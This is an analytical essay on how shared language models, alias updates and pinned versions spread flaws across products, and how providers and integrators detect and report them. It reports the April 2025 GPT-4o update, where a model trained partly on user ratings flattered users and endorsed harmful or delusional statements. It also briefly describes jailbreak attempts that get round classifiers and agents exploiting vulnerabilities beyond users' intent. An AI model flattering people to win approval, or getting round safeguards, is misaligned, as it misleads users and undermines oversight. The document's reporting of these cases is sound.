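Monoculture may be unfair because the same person could be rejected wherever they apply. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs. If all the firms used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would get every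 interview.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews matter mainly when they lead to jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though monoculture may change which ten. Kim and colleagues' second simulation, in which each firm had one job to fill, also weakens the case against monoculture in one respect. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from. However, firms did worse because the best applicants were less likely to be hired.

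Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could combine the judgements of many separate ones. In their simulations, the combined algorithm hired better people than the separate ones did, though they concede that it may not be practical to build. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives an upper limit on the total loss in a hiring market of this kind and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, now thinks monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

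Much of this defence depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm took anyone above a set score, a shared algorithm would exclude more people. A bank's fraud check is closer to that case, because approving one customer doesn't use up another's place. If all banks used the same faulty check, more people could end up with no account. Hedden and Raghavan also find that separate algorithms are better at discovering good options that a single one would overlook. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

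The safety worry is that many systems will fail in the same period, whoever their users are. One coding assistant's insecure code does not stop a thousand others from producing the same mistake, so the damage has no fixed cap. Simultaneous failures may be easier to notice, but they can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. Suppose that 1,000 products have an average of ten failures a day in total, and engineers can handle 50 a day. If failures are independent, the engineers will almost never fall behind. If an outage takes down all 1,000 products on 0.3% of days, about 29% of all failures exceed what the engineers can handle. If a fault instead takes down 307 products on 3.3% of days, the figure is about 84%.

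## Automatic updates and pinned versions

When a provider points an alias to a new model, every product that uses the alias changes models at about the same time, so a new flaw or a fix can reach thousands of products in a day. Pinned products change one by one, when their integrators decide to switch, so both flaws and fixes reach them later.

### The same update under an alias and under a pin

Suppose two products each send a million requests a day, and a flaw spoils one answer in a thousand. The first uses an alias that switches to each new version on the day of release. The second is pinned to a snapshot, and its integrator adopts each new version after 90 days unless someone has found a problem by then.

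| Case | Bad answers from the alias product | Bad answers from the pinned product |
|---|---|---|
| An update adds a flaw, and the provider withdraws it after 5 days | 5,000 | 0 |
| An update adds a flaw, and the provider releases a correction after 120 days | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| An update removes an old flaw that both products had | 0 | 90,000 |

In the second case, the pinned product switches to the flawed version on day 90, before anyone has found the flaw, and to the corrected version on day 210. The pin delays both the flaw and its correction by 90 days, so the integrator gains nothing.

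A fixed delay therefore helps only if other people use the new version first and find the new flaw before the integrator moves. Even then, it prevents at most 90 days of bad answers, while an old flaw that the update would have removed keeps causing them for the full 90. If updates remove as much trouble as they add, the pinned product does worse overall. An integrator can do better by adopting corrections quickly and other updates slowly, but it has to find out which updates are corrections.

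A provider may update an alias weeks after releasing a new snapshot. OpenAI waited 29 days before pointing `gpt-realtime-mini` and three other audio aliases to their snapshots of December 15, 2025. Its `chat-latest` alias follows whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026, and has moved it at least five times since, most recently on November 24. In June the alias pointed to ChatGPT's "Instant" model. By August it pointed to the newest model for paying subscribers, so integrators who followed it may have ended up with a different type of model as well as a newer one. OpenAI recommends `chat-latest` for testing and its main model families for production.

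### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an automatic update gone wrong happened in ChatGPT, where OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model with a new version on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

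Problems appeared almost at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

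OpenAI had combined several changes in this update, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. Another was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company had also run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on the new version before release. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while this flaw affected people asking for ordinary advice.

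OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one. The company compared ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new model. But user ratings had also been one of the training rewards, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on this test. A larger test would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

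The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because the measurements were positive. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let such impressions block a release even when the measurements are positive.

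Other automatic updates have lasted very different lengths of time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that the company withdrew in June 2025 after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 would think in ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, and corrected this 25 days later, on February 4. Users can easily miss a small reduction in thinking, whereas excessive flattery is obvious to them.

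### Whether the flawed version reached the API

The flawed update did not reach integrators who had pinned a GPT-4o snapshot. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the newest dated snapshot is still the one from November 20, 2024, five months before the update. The general alias `gpt-4o` points to one of these snapshots, so it could not have carried the update either. The exception is `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias OpenAI offered to integrators who wanted the model used in ChatGPT.

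The evidence about that alias conflicts. On the day of the release, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. A day later, The Decoder wrote that `chatgpt-4o-latest` "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model", which could simply describe how the alias normally worked. OpenAI announced that its March update to GPT-4o was available under the alias, but its announcement of the April update did not mention the API. OpenAI's separate list of API changes has no entry for either update, so the missing April entry is weak evidence that the API did not receive that update.

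The flawed version therefore probably did not reach the API before OpenAI withdrew it. If it did, only products using `chatgpt-4o-latest` could have received it, and OpenAI's rollback would have removed it from them without any work by their integrators.

The same alias shows that integrators can't always pin the version they want. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model, but Wu found that it never did. Anyone who preferred the March version had to use the alias, which OpenAI could change at any time and removed in February 2026, days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

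### Why integrators pin

Researchers pin model versions so that others can repeat their work. In *Feature Request*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user asks for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model that "won't change out from under published results". Another replies that this model suits their product far better than the standard GPT-5, but that they can't pin it.

To find out why a product rejected a customer in March, auditors too have to know which model it was using then, and they can't determine that from an alias.

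In regulated fields such as medical devices and drug manufacturing, companies generally have to show that important software works for its intended purpose and assess changes before using them. If a supplier tests a model on 500 patient records, the results are evidence about that version only. If the supplier accesses the model through an alias, the model's provider could replace it overnight with a version that nobody at the supplier has tested.

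Integrators also pin because upgrades can break prompts that work. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* warns that the same instructions could work differently after a move between the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o. OpenAI does not class this as a breaking change, so integrators can't count on a special warning. *LLM API Versioning and Model Migration*, a set of personal engineering notes by the developer alivedise, describes a healthcare company that moved from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new model gave unrequested diagnoses, used five times as many tokens and produced output that the company's software couldn't read. Repairing the product took more than 400 hours. Because the source is informal, these figures serve only as an illustration.

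A pinned version may also be less stable than integrators expect. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the August 6, 2024, snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents. The researchers found a strong effect over eight runs in May 2026, but when they repeated the experiment in June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They consider an unannounced change to the model the only plausible explanation. However, a change in the serving software could also alter the results, and eight exact zeros might come from a fault in the experiment, such as failed requests that the code recorded as ties. Although this is a single case, it gives integrators a reason to keep testing pinned models.

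### Upgrades that raise the average and break individual tasks

An integrator who compares two versions by their average scores may not see which tasks will stop working. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such failures in upgrades between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 500 questions on specialist knowledge, 100 hard mathematics problems and 300 tests of whether a model follows detailed instructions. They gave each question to each model 50 times, collecting 135,000 answers, and changed only the model name in the request.

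A question counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance under a statistical test adjusted for the number of questions. Repeating the analysis 1,000 times with answers shuffled between the two models produced essentially no reliable changes, so the changes in the real data are very unlikely to be noise.

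| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
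| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those, answers to between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. An integrator who approved upgrades based on the average alone would have accepted all six.

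Some of the damage matters only to certain products. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A program that expects an exact format could fail even where a person reading the answers might notice no decline.

Skipping a version can also save an integrator some work. In mathematics, Xu and Wu found that results changed reliably on 23% of the problems between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and on 24% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on some problems had evidently improved and then worsened, or the reverse. An integrator who stayed on GPT-5.4 until Sol came out would have had fewer changes to deal with, but would have missed GPT-5.5's better mathematics.

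These percentages are probably too high for many products. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because a question that every model always answers correctly cannot reveal a change. A support chatbot that handles easier questions should have fewer regressions. The study also covers only one company's models, and 6% of the mathematics set is just six problems.

### How many projects leave the version open

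Two studies searched open-source software for "code smells", habits that aren't bugs but tend to cause trouble later, such as calling a model without pinning its version. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) examined 200 Python projects and found unpinned calls in 72 of them (36%). They checked 23 of their detection tool's alerts for unpinned calls by hand, and 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed.

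In their larger study, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found unpinned calls in 381 of 692 projects, or 55%. When they compared the tool's results with hand-labelled files, 86.6% of its alerts for unpinned calls were correct, and it found 85.7% of the real cases. Many of its mistakes arose because it reads one file at a time, while a project may set the model name in another file.

The difference between 36% and 55% doesn't show that pinning has become rarer, because the second study used a newer version of the tool and included less popular projects. Both figures also include any project with at least one call that doesn't name a snapshot, even if its other calls do. Commercial products may also differ from open-source ones. Still, aliases appear to be common enough that both a provider's bad update and its correction would reach many products immediately.

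Both studies advise integrators to always pin the model version, record it with each run and change it only through a controlled process. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues add that a project should send all its model calls through one piece of code, and that automated checks should reject any alias. The tool flagged an average of about 40 unpinned calls per affected project. Keeping the model name in one place would also make upgrades easier, because the integrator would have only one line to change.

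This advice makes a product more predictable, but neither study measured how long pinned projects go on using versions with known flaws.

### Regression tests and staged upgrades

Integrators who pin a model version will miss fewer corrections if they make upgrades easy enough to do often. They usually do this with a regression test, running a saved set of real tasks on the old and new versions and checking whether any results got worse. The set has to be large enough to catch the damage. If an upgrade damages 5% of a product's tasks, a random sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of the damaged ones. With 60 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%.

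Each task also needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across their nine comparisons showed up as a change from right to wrong, and ten looked like improvements. If a task's success rate drops from 100% to 80%, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the drop, while ten runs have an 11% chance.

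A regression test can miss flaws nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy, so integrators can follow it with a staged upgrade. They send a small share of requests to the new version, have people read some of the answers, and increase the share if nothing seems wrong. In the example of a million requests a day, moving 1% of them to a version with a new flaw would produce ten bad answers a day instead of 1,000.

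The same caution prolongs the harm when the new version is a correction. If only 1% of requests go to the corrected version, the other 99% still produce 990 bad answers a day, or almost 14,000 over a two-week trial. For a serious flaw, such as wrong drug doses, it makes sense to run the most important tests and move all requests within a day or two, even if some answers then come back in the wrong format. The integrator's code can catch a formatting error but may be unable to recognise a wrong dose.

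Providers can help by releasing a new snapshot a few weeks before they move the alias to it, as OpenAI did with its audio models. Integrators can then test the new snapshot by name and, if they find a problem, pin the old one before the alias moves. But if the new snapshot fixes a serious flaw, products on the alias keep that flaw for those weeks unless their integrators switch to the new snapshot early.

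Tests remain useful between upgrades because the software around a pinned model can change. After fixing the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI advised integrators whose products use images to rerun their evaluations.

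## Whether many separate users find a flaw sooner or later

No test set covers everything that users will ask, so some flaws appear only after a model enters service. A widely used model then has thousands of integrators and millions of users who might notice them. Having so many users helps when a single bad answer is enough to reveal a flaw. But if the only sign is a slightly higher error rate, the evidence is split among thousands of companies, which can delay or prevent the flaw's discovery.

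### Unusual requests reach a flaw sooner

Suppose a model fails badly on one request in a million, such as those with dates in a particular regional format. A product that makes 1,000 calls a day would receive such a request about once every 2.7 years, while 1,000 products of that size would together receive about one a day. Their users also know different things. A pharmacist may see at once that a dose is impossible when a software tester would miss it.

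In the spring of 2026, ordinary use of Claude Code exposed a bug that discarded the model's reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. A customer could run into it by leaving a session open over lunch. According to Anthropic, the bug had gone undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and the staff's own use of the product.

Users can also react within days to a flaw that anyone can recognise, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter them.

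### One extra error among a hundred

A single integrator sees much less. If they get an odd answer, they may well suspect their own prompt, since they changed it last and it is the only part they can fix. They may send the request again, get a good answer and move on, or add an instruction that hides the problem. They have little reason to tell other integrators, some of whom are competitors, and sharing their logs could expose customers' private details.

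Suppose 1,000 products each make 1,000 calls a day. Ordinary errors occur once in every 100 calls, and a new flaw adds one more in every 10,000 calls.

| Over ten days | One product | All 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Ordinary errors expected | 100 | 100,000 |
| Random variation (one standard deviation) | 10 | 315 |
| Errors added by the flaw | 1 | 1,000 |
| Added errors divided by random variation | 0.1 | 3.2 |

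The one extra error disappears in the product's normal variation, but the pooled excess of 1,000 would rarely occur by chance. If N is the number of calls, p the ordinary error rate and d the rate the flaw adds, the ratio in the last row is

d √N / √[p(1 − p)]

The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of calls, so 1,000 times as many calls make it about 32 times as high. A single product would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to collect as much evidence as the pool collects in ten days. The flaw adds 100 bad answers a day until someone finds it.

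Waiting for complaints doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every integrator contacts the provider after counting at least 120 errors in ten days. With no flaw, about 28 of the 1,000 integrators would reach that number by chance. With the flaw, about 35 would. The provider would receive seven more complaints than usual, but the total varies by about five anyway.

The figure of 3.2 is also a best case, because it assumes that somebody knows the ordinary error rate exactly. If they estimate it from the previous ten days, random variation in that estimate reduces the signal to 2.2 standard deviations. A week of unusually difficult requests could also raise the error rate from 1% to 1.01%, the same increase that the flaw causes.

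### Logs, consent and a way to recognise errors

To pool the evidence, somebody has to record how many calls each model version handled and how many went wrong. Providers can easily count calls, but they often can't tell whether an answer was correct. The integrator may discover an error when a customer disputes a price, long after the provider has processed the request.

Integrators and their customers also have to agree to share what they know, but they wouldn't have to share much. If each of the 1,000 integrators reported only its daily number of calls and errors, the totals would contain the same signal without any customer's text. Counts can only show that something has changed, so an engineer looking for the cause would still need to see some of the bad answers.

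Integrators would also need a common way to recognise an error. If they used an automatic checker that caught every real error but also flagged 5% of good answers, the false alarms would raise the random variation from 315 to about 750 and cut the signal to 1.3 standard deviations. A flaw is easier to detect if it produces something that otherwise almost never occurs, such as Thai characters in an English answer, because hardly any ordinary errors could be confused with it. About 630 of the 1,000 integrators would then have at least one unmistakable example within ten days.

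Privacy protections can hide rare flaws. Anthropic Insights, for example, is a system that groups similar conversations and has Claude write a short description of each group. It drops any group that falls below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. This makes customers harder to identify, but a rare flaw, or one confined to a single large account, could disappear from the results.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

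The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 were in the serving software, so the provider had access to every layer involved. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives most of the dates, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* adds the dates for the cloud platforms.

| Fault | Introduced | Found | Repaired | Requests affected |
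|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | By September 4 | September 4; Google's cloud September 16, Amazon's September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output on some Google chips | August 25 | By September 2 | September 2 | No figure given |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens | August 25 or 26 | By September 4; in Opus 3, by September 12 | Haiku 3.5 September 4, Opus 3 September 12 | No figure given |

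Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's incident record, detailed user reports helped it isolate the routing and compiler faults.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very large by the standard of the worked example. If the ordinary error rate was 1% and every misrouted request had produced an additional error, one product making 1,000 calls a day could have detected the fault in two days by counting errors, whereas Anthropic took about a month. Most misrouted requests probably still received an acceptable answer, since Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that its tests were not sensitive enough to detect the damage. If only one misrouted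 request in 20 had produced an error, a single product would have needed more than 600 days to detect the fault, but the pool of 1,000 products would have needed less than one day.

The harm was also uneven, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send follow-up requests there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some of them must have had many in a row while their colleagues had none. Someone who gets a run of bad answers is more likely to notice a fault, but will find it harder to convince people whose own answers are fine.

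Customers on the cloud platforms had even less reason to believe the complaints. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs didn't affect those platforms. Comparing platforms would have provided a valuable clue, because the same model was behaving worse on one than on another, but an integrator who bought Claude through only one platform couldn't compare them.

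Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the routing fault much worse. Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes in its systems, so it didn't immediately connect the two.

The compiler fault was the hardest to pin down. The sampling software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault could come and go depending on which calculations ran before it, or whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and then work, so a user who tried again might reasonably have blamed chance. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but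 withdrew the change there as a precaution, and it replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and now tests new deployments for unexpected characters. InfoQ quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations. He was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. Such a test could have compared the approximate method with the exact one without user traffic, but to catch the fault it would have had to include the conditions that triggered it.

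### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In 2026 the faults were in Claude Code and related products, and each affected a different group of sessions.

| Change | Introduced | Found | Repaired | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | Complaints began soon afterwards | April 7 | User feedback |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | March 26 | Cause confirmed after more than a week | April 10 | User reports and reproducible examples |
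| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | By April 20 | April 20 | Removing lines of the prompt and running wider tests |

Anthropic's account does not give the share of requests that any of the three faults affected. Its engineers began investigating in early March, before two of the faults existed, so the symptoms changed during the investigation. At first, neither the staff's use of Claude Code nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems users reported.

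Part of the reason was that many employees used a different build from the one customers had. While engineers were looking for the lost reasoning, an experiment on the company's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Having many customers helped because they used the product in circumstances that staff did not.

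The lost reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored text from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. Those customers had found the same bug as the people who complained of forgetfulness, but the two complaints looked unrelated.

The last fault had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found it only because the earlier complaints had prompted a broader search, in which engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One of the additional evaluations showed the 3% drop, which would be hard for any individual user to distinguish from chance variation.

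### Finding a change without finding its cause

One customer had enough data to study the decline independently. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published a complaint that drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, after reading less of it, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

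The analysis was much less successful at identifying the cause. Laurenzo blamed updates from February, including one that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. The symptoms fit the faults Anthropic later described, two of which were active by the time of the complaint. But none of those faults dates from February, so they can't explain a decline that began then. Even a large log records only what a product did, and any of several changes to the prompt, settings or model could have produced the same log.

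A gateway between the customer and the model can obscure the cause further. LiteLLM's *Bedrock invoke prompt caching incident* describes a failure in July 2026, when Claude Code sessions routed through its gateway to Amazon's Bedrock could lose their stored text. The only sign was the number of tokens read from storage, which LiteLLM's tests and monitoring did not measure. A customer who saw only a higher bill would have had to consider Claude Code, the gateway, Bedrock and the model as possible causes. Integrators can narrow the search by recording each task's cost, token counts, model version and prompt, since a fault may show up in the cost or token counts before anyone notices a worse answer.

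Automated workflows make attribution even harder, because nobody reads the intermediate answers. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who found drops in quality obvious in conversation but didn't notice them in an automated process until several tasks later. By then, the integrator has to work out both which step went wrong and which company was responsible. Thousands of products can therefore share a model while very few people see its flaws.

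### Who may read the conversations

In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Willison (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, highlights the company's admission that these rules kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Users who submit a bad answer as feedback give engineers both the evidence and permission to read it.

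Some business customers go further and have an agreement that the provider will keep none of their data. Anthropic restricted this for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that from June 9, 2026, the company would keep requests and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers its most capable models. The change affected only organisations with zero-retention agreements. Amazon enforced it through Bedrock, where customers who have chosen zero retention get an error when they call a model that requires storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

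The rule was meant to detect misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and each can look harmless alone. A classifier that checks each request separately and then discards it can miss the pattern for the same reason an integrator misses one extra error among a hundred. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets the company study and counter such attacks.

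Although Anthropic kept the data, its staff could read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, so engineers could not freely search for wrong prices or bad code. A customer who suspected a fault could open its own records to Anthropic, but it had to do so within 30 days, after which the company normally deleted the data. That is about as long as the routing fault of 2025 lasted, and much shorter than the four months OpenAI took to trace its models' tendency to mention goblins.

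Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 of them. The records stay in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated systems examine a moving window of traffic and send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention until the new system was ready.

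In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a monitoring system that entered public beta in November. The system looks for misuse and for agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as one that exploits a software vulnerability to reach an internal database. Its warnings contain no requests or answers, and on Amazon's and Google's platforms the cloud company runs the monitoring.

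This monitoring could reveal a dangerous model-wide flaw, but it divides the evidence among customers. If the same flaw led agents at 50 banks to break into databases, each bank's security team would receive its own warning and could read only its own bank's conversations. Unless Anthropic or the cloud companies matched the warnings, the banks would have to share their findings to discover the common problem. The monitoring is not designed to find ordinary mistakes, so an agent that misread an invoice would not trigger a warning.

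### Testing the model from outside

Researchers can avoid using customers' data by sending their own requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token in return. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, on a logarithmic scale. These vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers averaged them and tested whether the difference between two periods was larger than chance would produce. In trials on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two older methods.

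Researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes across the 147 endpoints run by six of those providers. The method can't establish whether a change came from the weights, the software or the machines, or whether it made the answers worse. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by searching for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the answers. Its method worked on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

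*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift behind an unchanged model name from the substitution of one model for another. Outside checks work well for drift that affects every request. They are weaker against a fault like the misrouting of August 2025, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, an hourly check would reach a wrong server only about once every five days. They also can't detect a flaw that a snapshot has had since its release, because there is no change to observe.

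### Which flaws stay hidden

A large and varied group of users has the greatest advantage over a small one in finding flaws that appear only in unusual circumstances and produce plainly wrong results. A small group might never leave a session idle for an hour at the right moment, and a company's own testers might never type the request that triggers a failure. One person with a reproducible example can be enough, without combining statistics from many users, if the example reaches someone who can act on it.

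When users work separately, the hardest flaws to detect are slight increases in mistakes that models already make. If a model leaves an important clause out of contract summaries a little more often, each law firm will see a familiar kind of omission and correct it, if it notices at all. The flaw is even harder to detect in a pinned snapshot that has always had it, because integrators have no better period to compare it with. Having more firms use the model doesn't help unless somebody collects their results.

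A provider can look for such a flaw without customer data by repeating questions that the model otherwise always answers correctly. With no ordinary errors to hide it, a flaw that affects one call in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 calls. The pooled example used 10 million. The test questions have to trigger the flaw as often as real requests do, and the calls have to pass through the same servers as those requests. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

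## How integrators learn that a model has a flaw

A pharmacist who sees a medical chatbot recommend an impossible dose has evidence that could protect users of many other products. That evidence has to reach the model's provider and then every integrator using the same version, and any company along the way can fail to pass it on.

### From the person who finds a flaw to the provider

The pharmacist sees only the chatbot, so the complaint goes first to the business that offers it, which may have no channel for such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability policies of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 policies mentioned AI risks. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel.

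A report about a model's behaviour may still fall outside the policy. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but only three accepted reports of them. Seven mentioned hallucinations (invented facts), and one accepted reports of them. Five companies excluded some AI problems because nobody could reproduce them reliably, which is true of many of the flaws hardest to find. However, these are mostly rules for security programmes, and some providers take reports about model behaviour elsewhere.

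A report that does get through often lacks the most useful detail, the model's version. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases in *FLARE-AI*. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most either asked only for the model's name or left the version to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version and how the user reached the model. The pharmacist can't see the version, though the chatbot's maker could add it from its logs. Without it, the provider might test its newest snapshot, find nothing wrong and close the report while the older snapshot keeps giving bad doses.

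Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone who wants to warn five companies usually has to fill in five forms. The researchers' system, FLARE-AI, replaces these with one form with six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, security bodies and databases. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach based partly on Longpre's 2025 work on flaw reporting. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they leave flaws that spread through APIs to future work. FLARE-AI therefore does more to help reports reach providers than to help information get back to integrators.

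### From the provider to integrators and their customers

Providers often announce problems on pages that integrators must remember to check. OpenAI put its advice about the image bug of September 2026 in its changelog, and Anthropic described the server faults of 2025 in an incident record and a later article. An email is more direct, but it goes to the account holder, which may be a gateway or a software vendor. If each company in a chain has a 70% chance of reading a warning and acting on it or passing it on, the warning reaches 70% of direct integrators, 49% of the businesses that build on their products and 34% of those one step further away.

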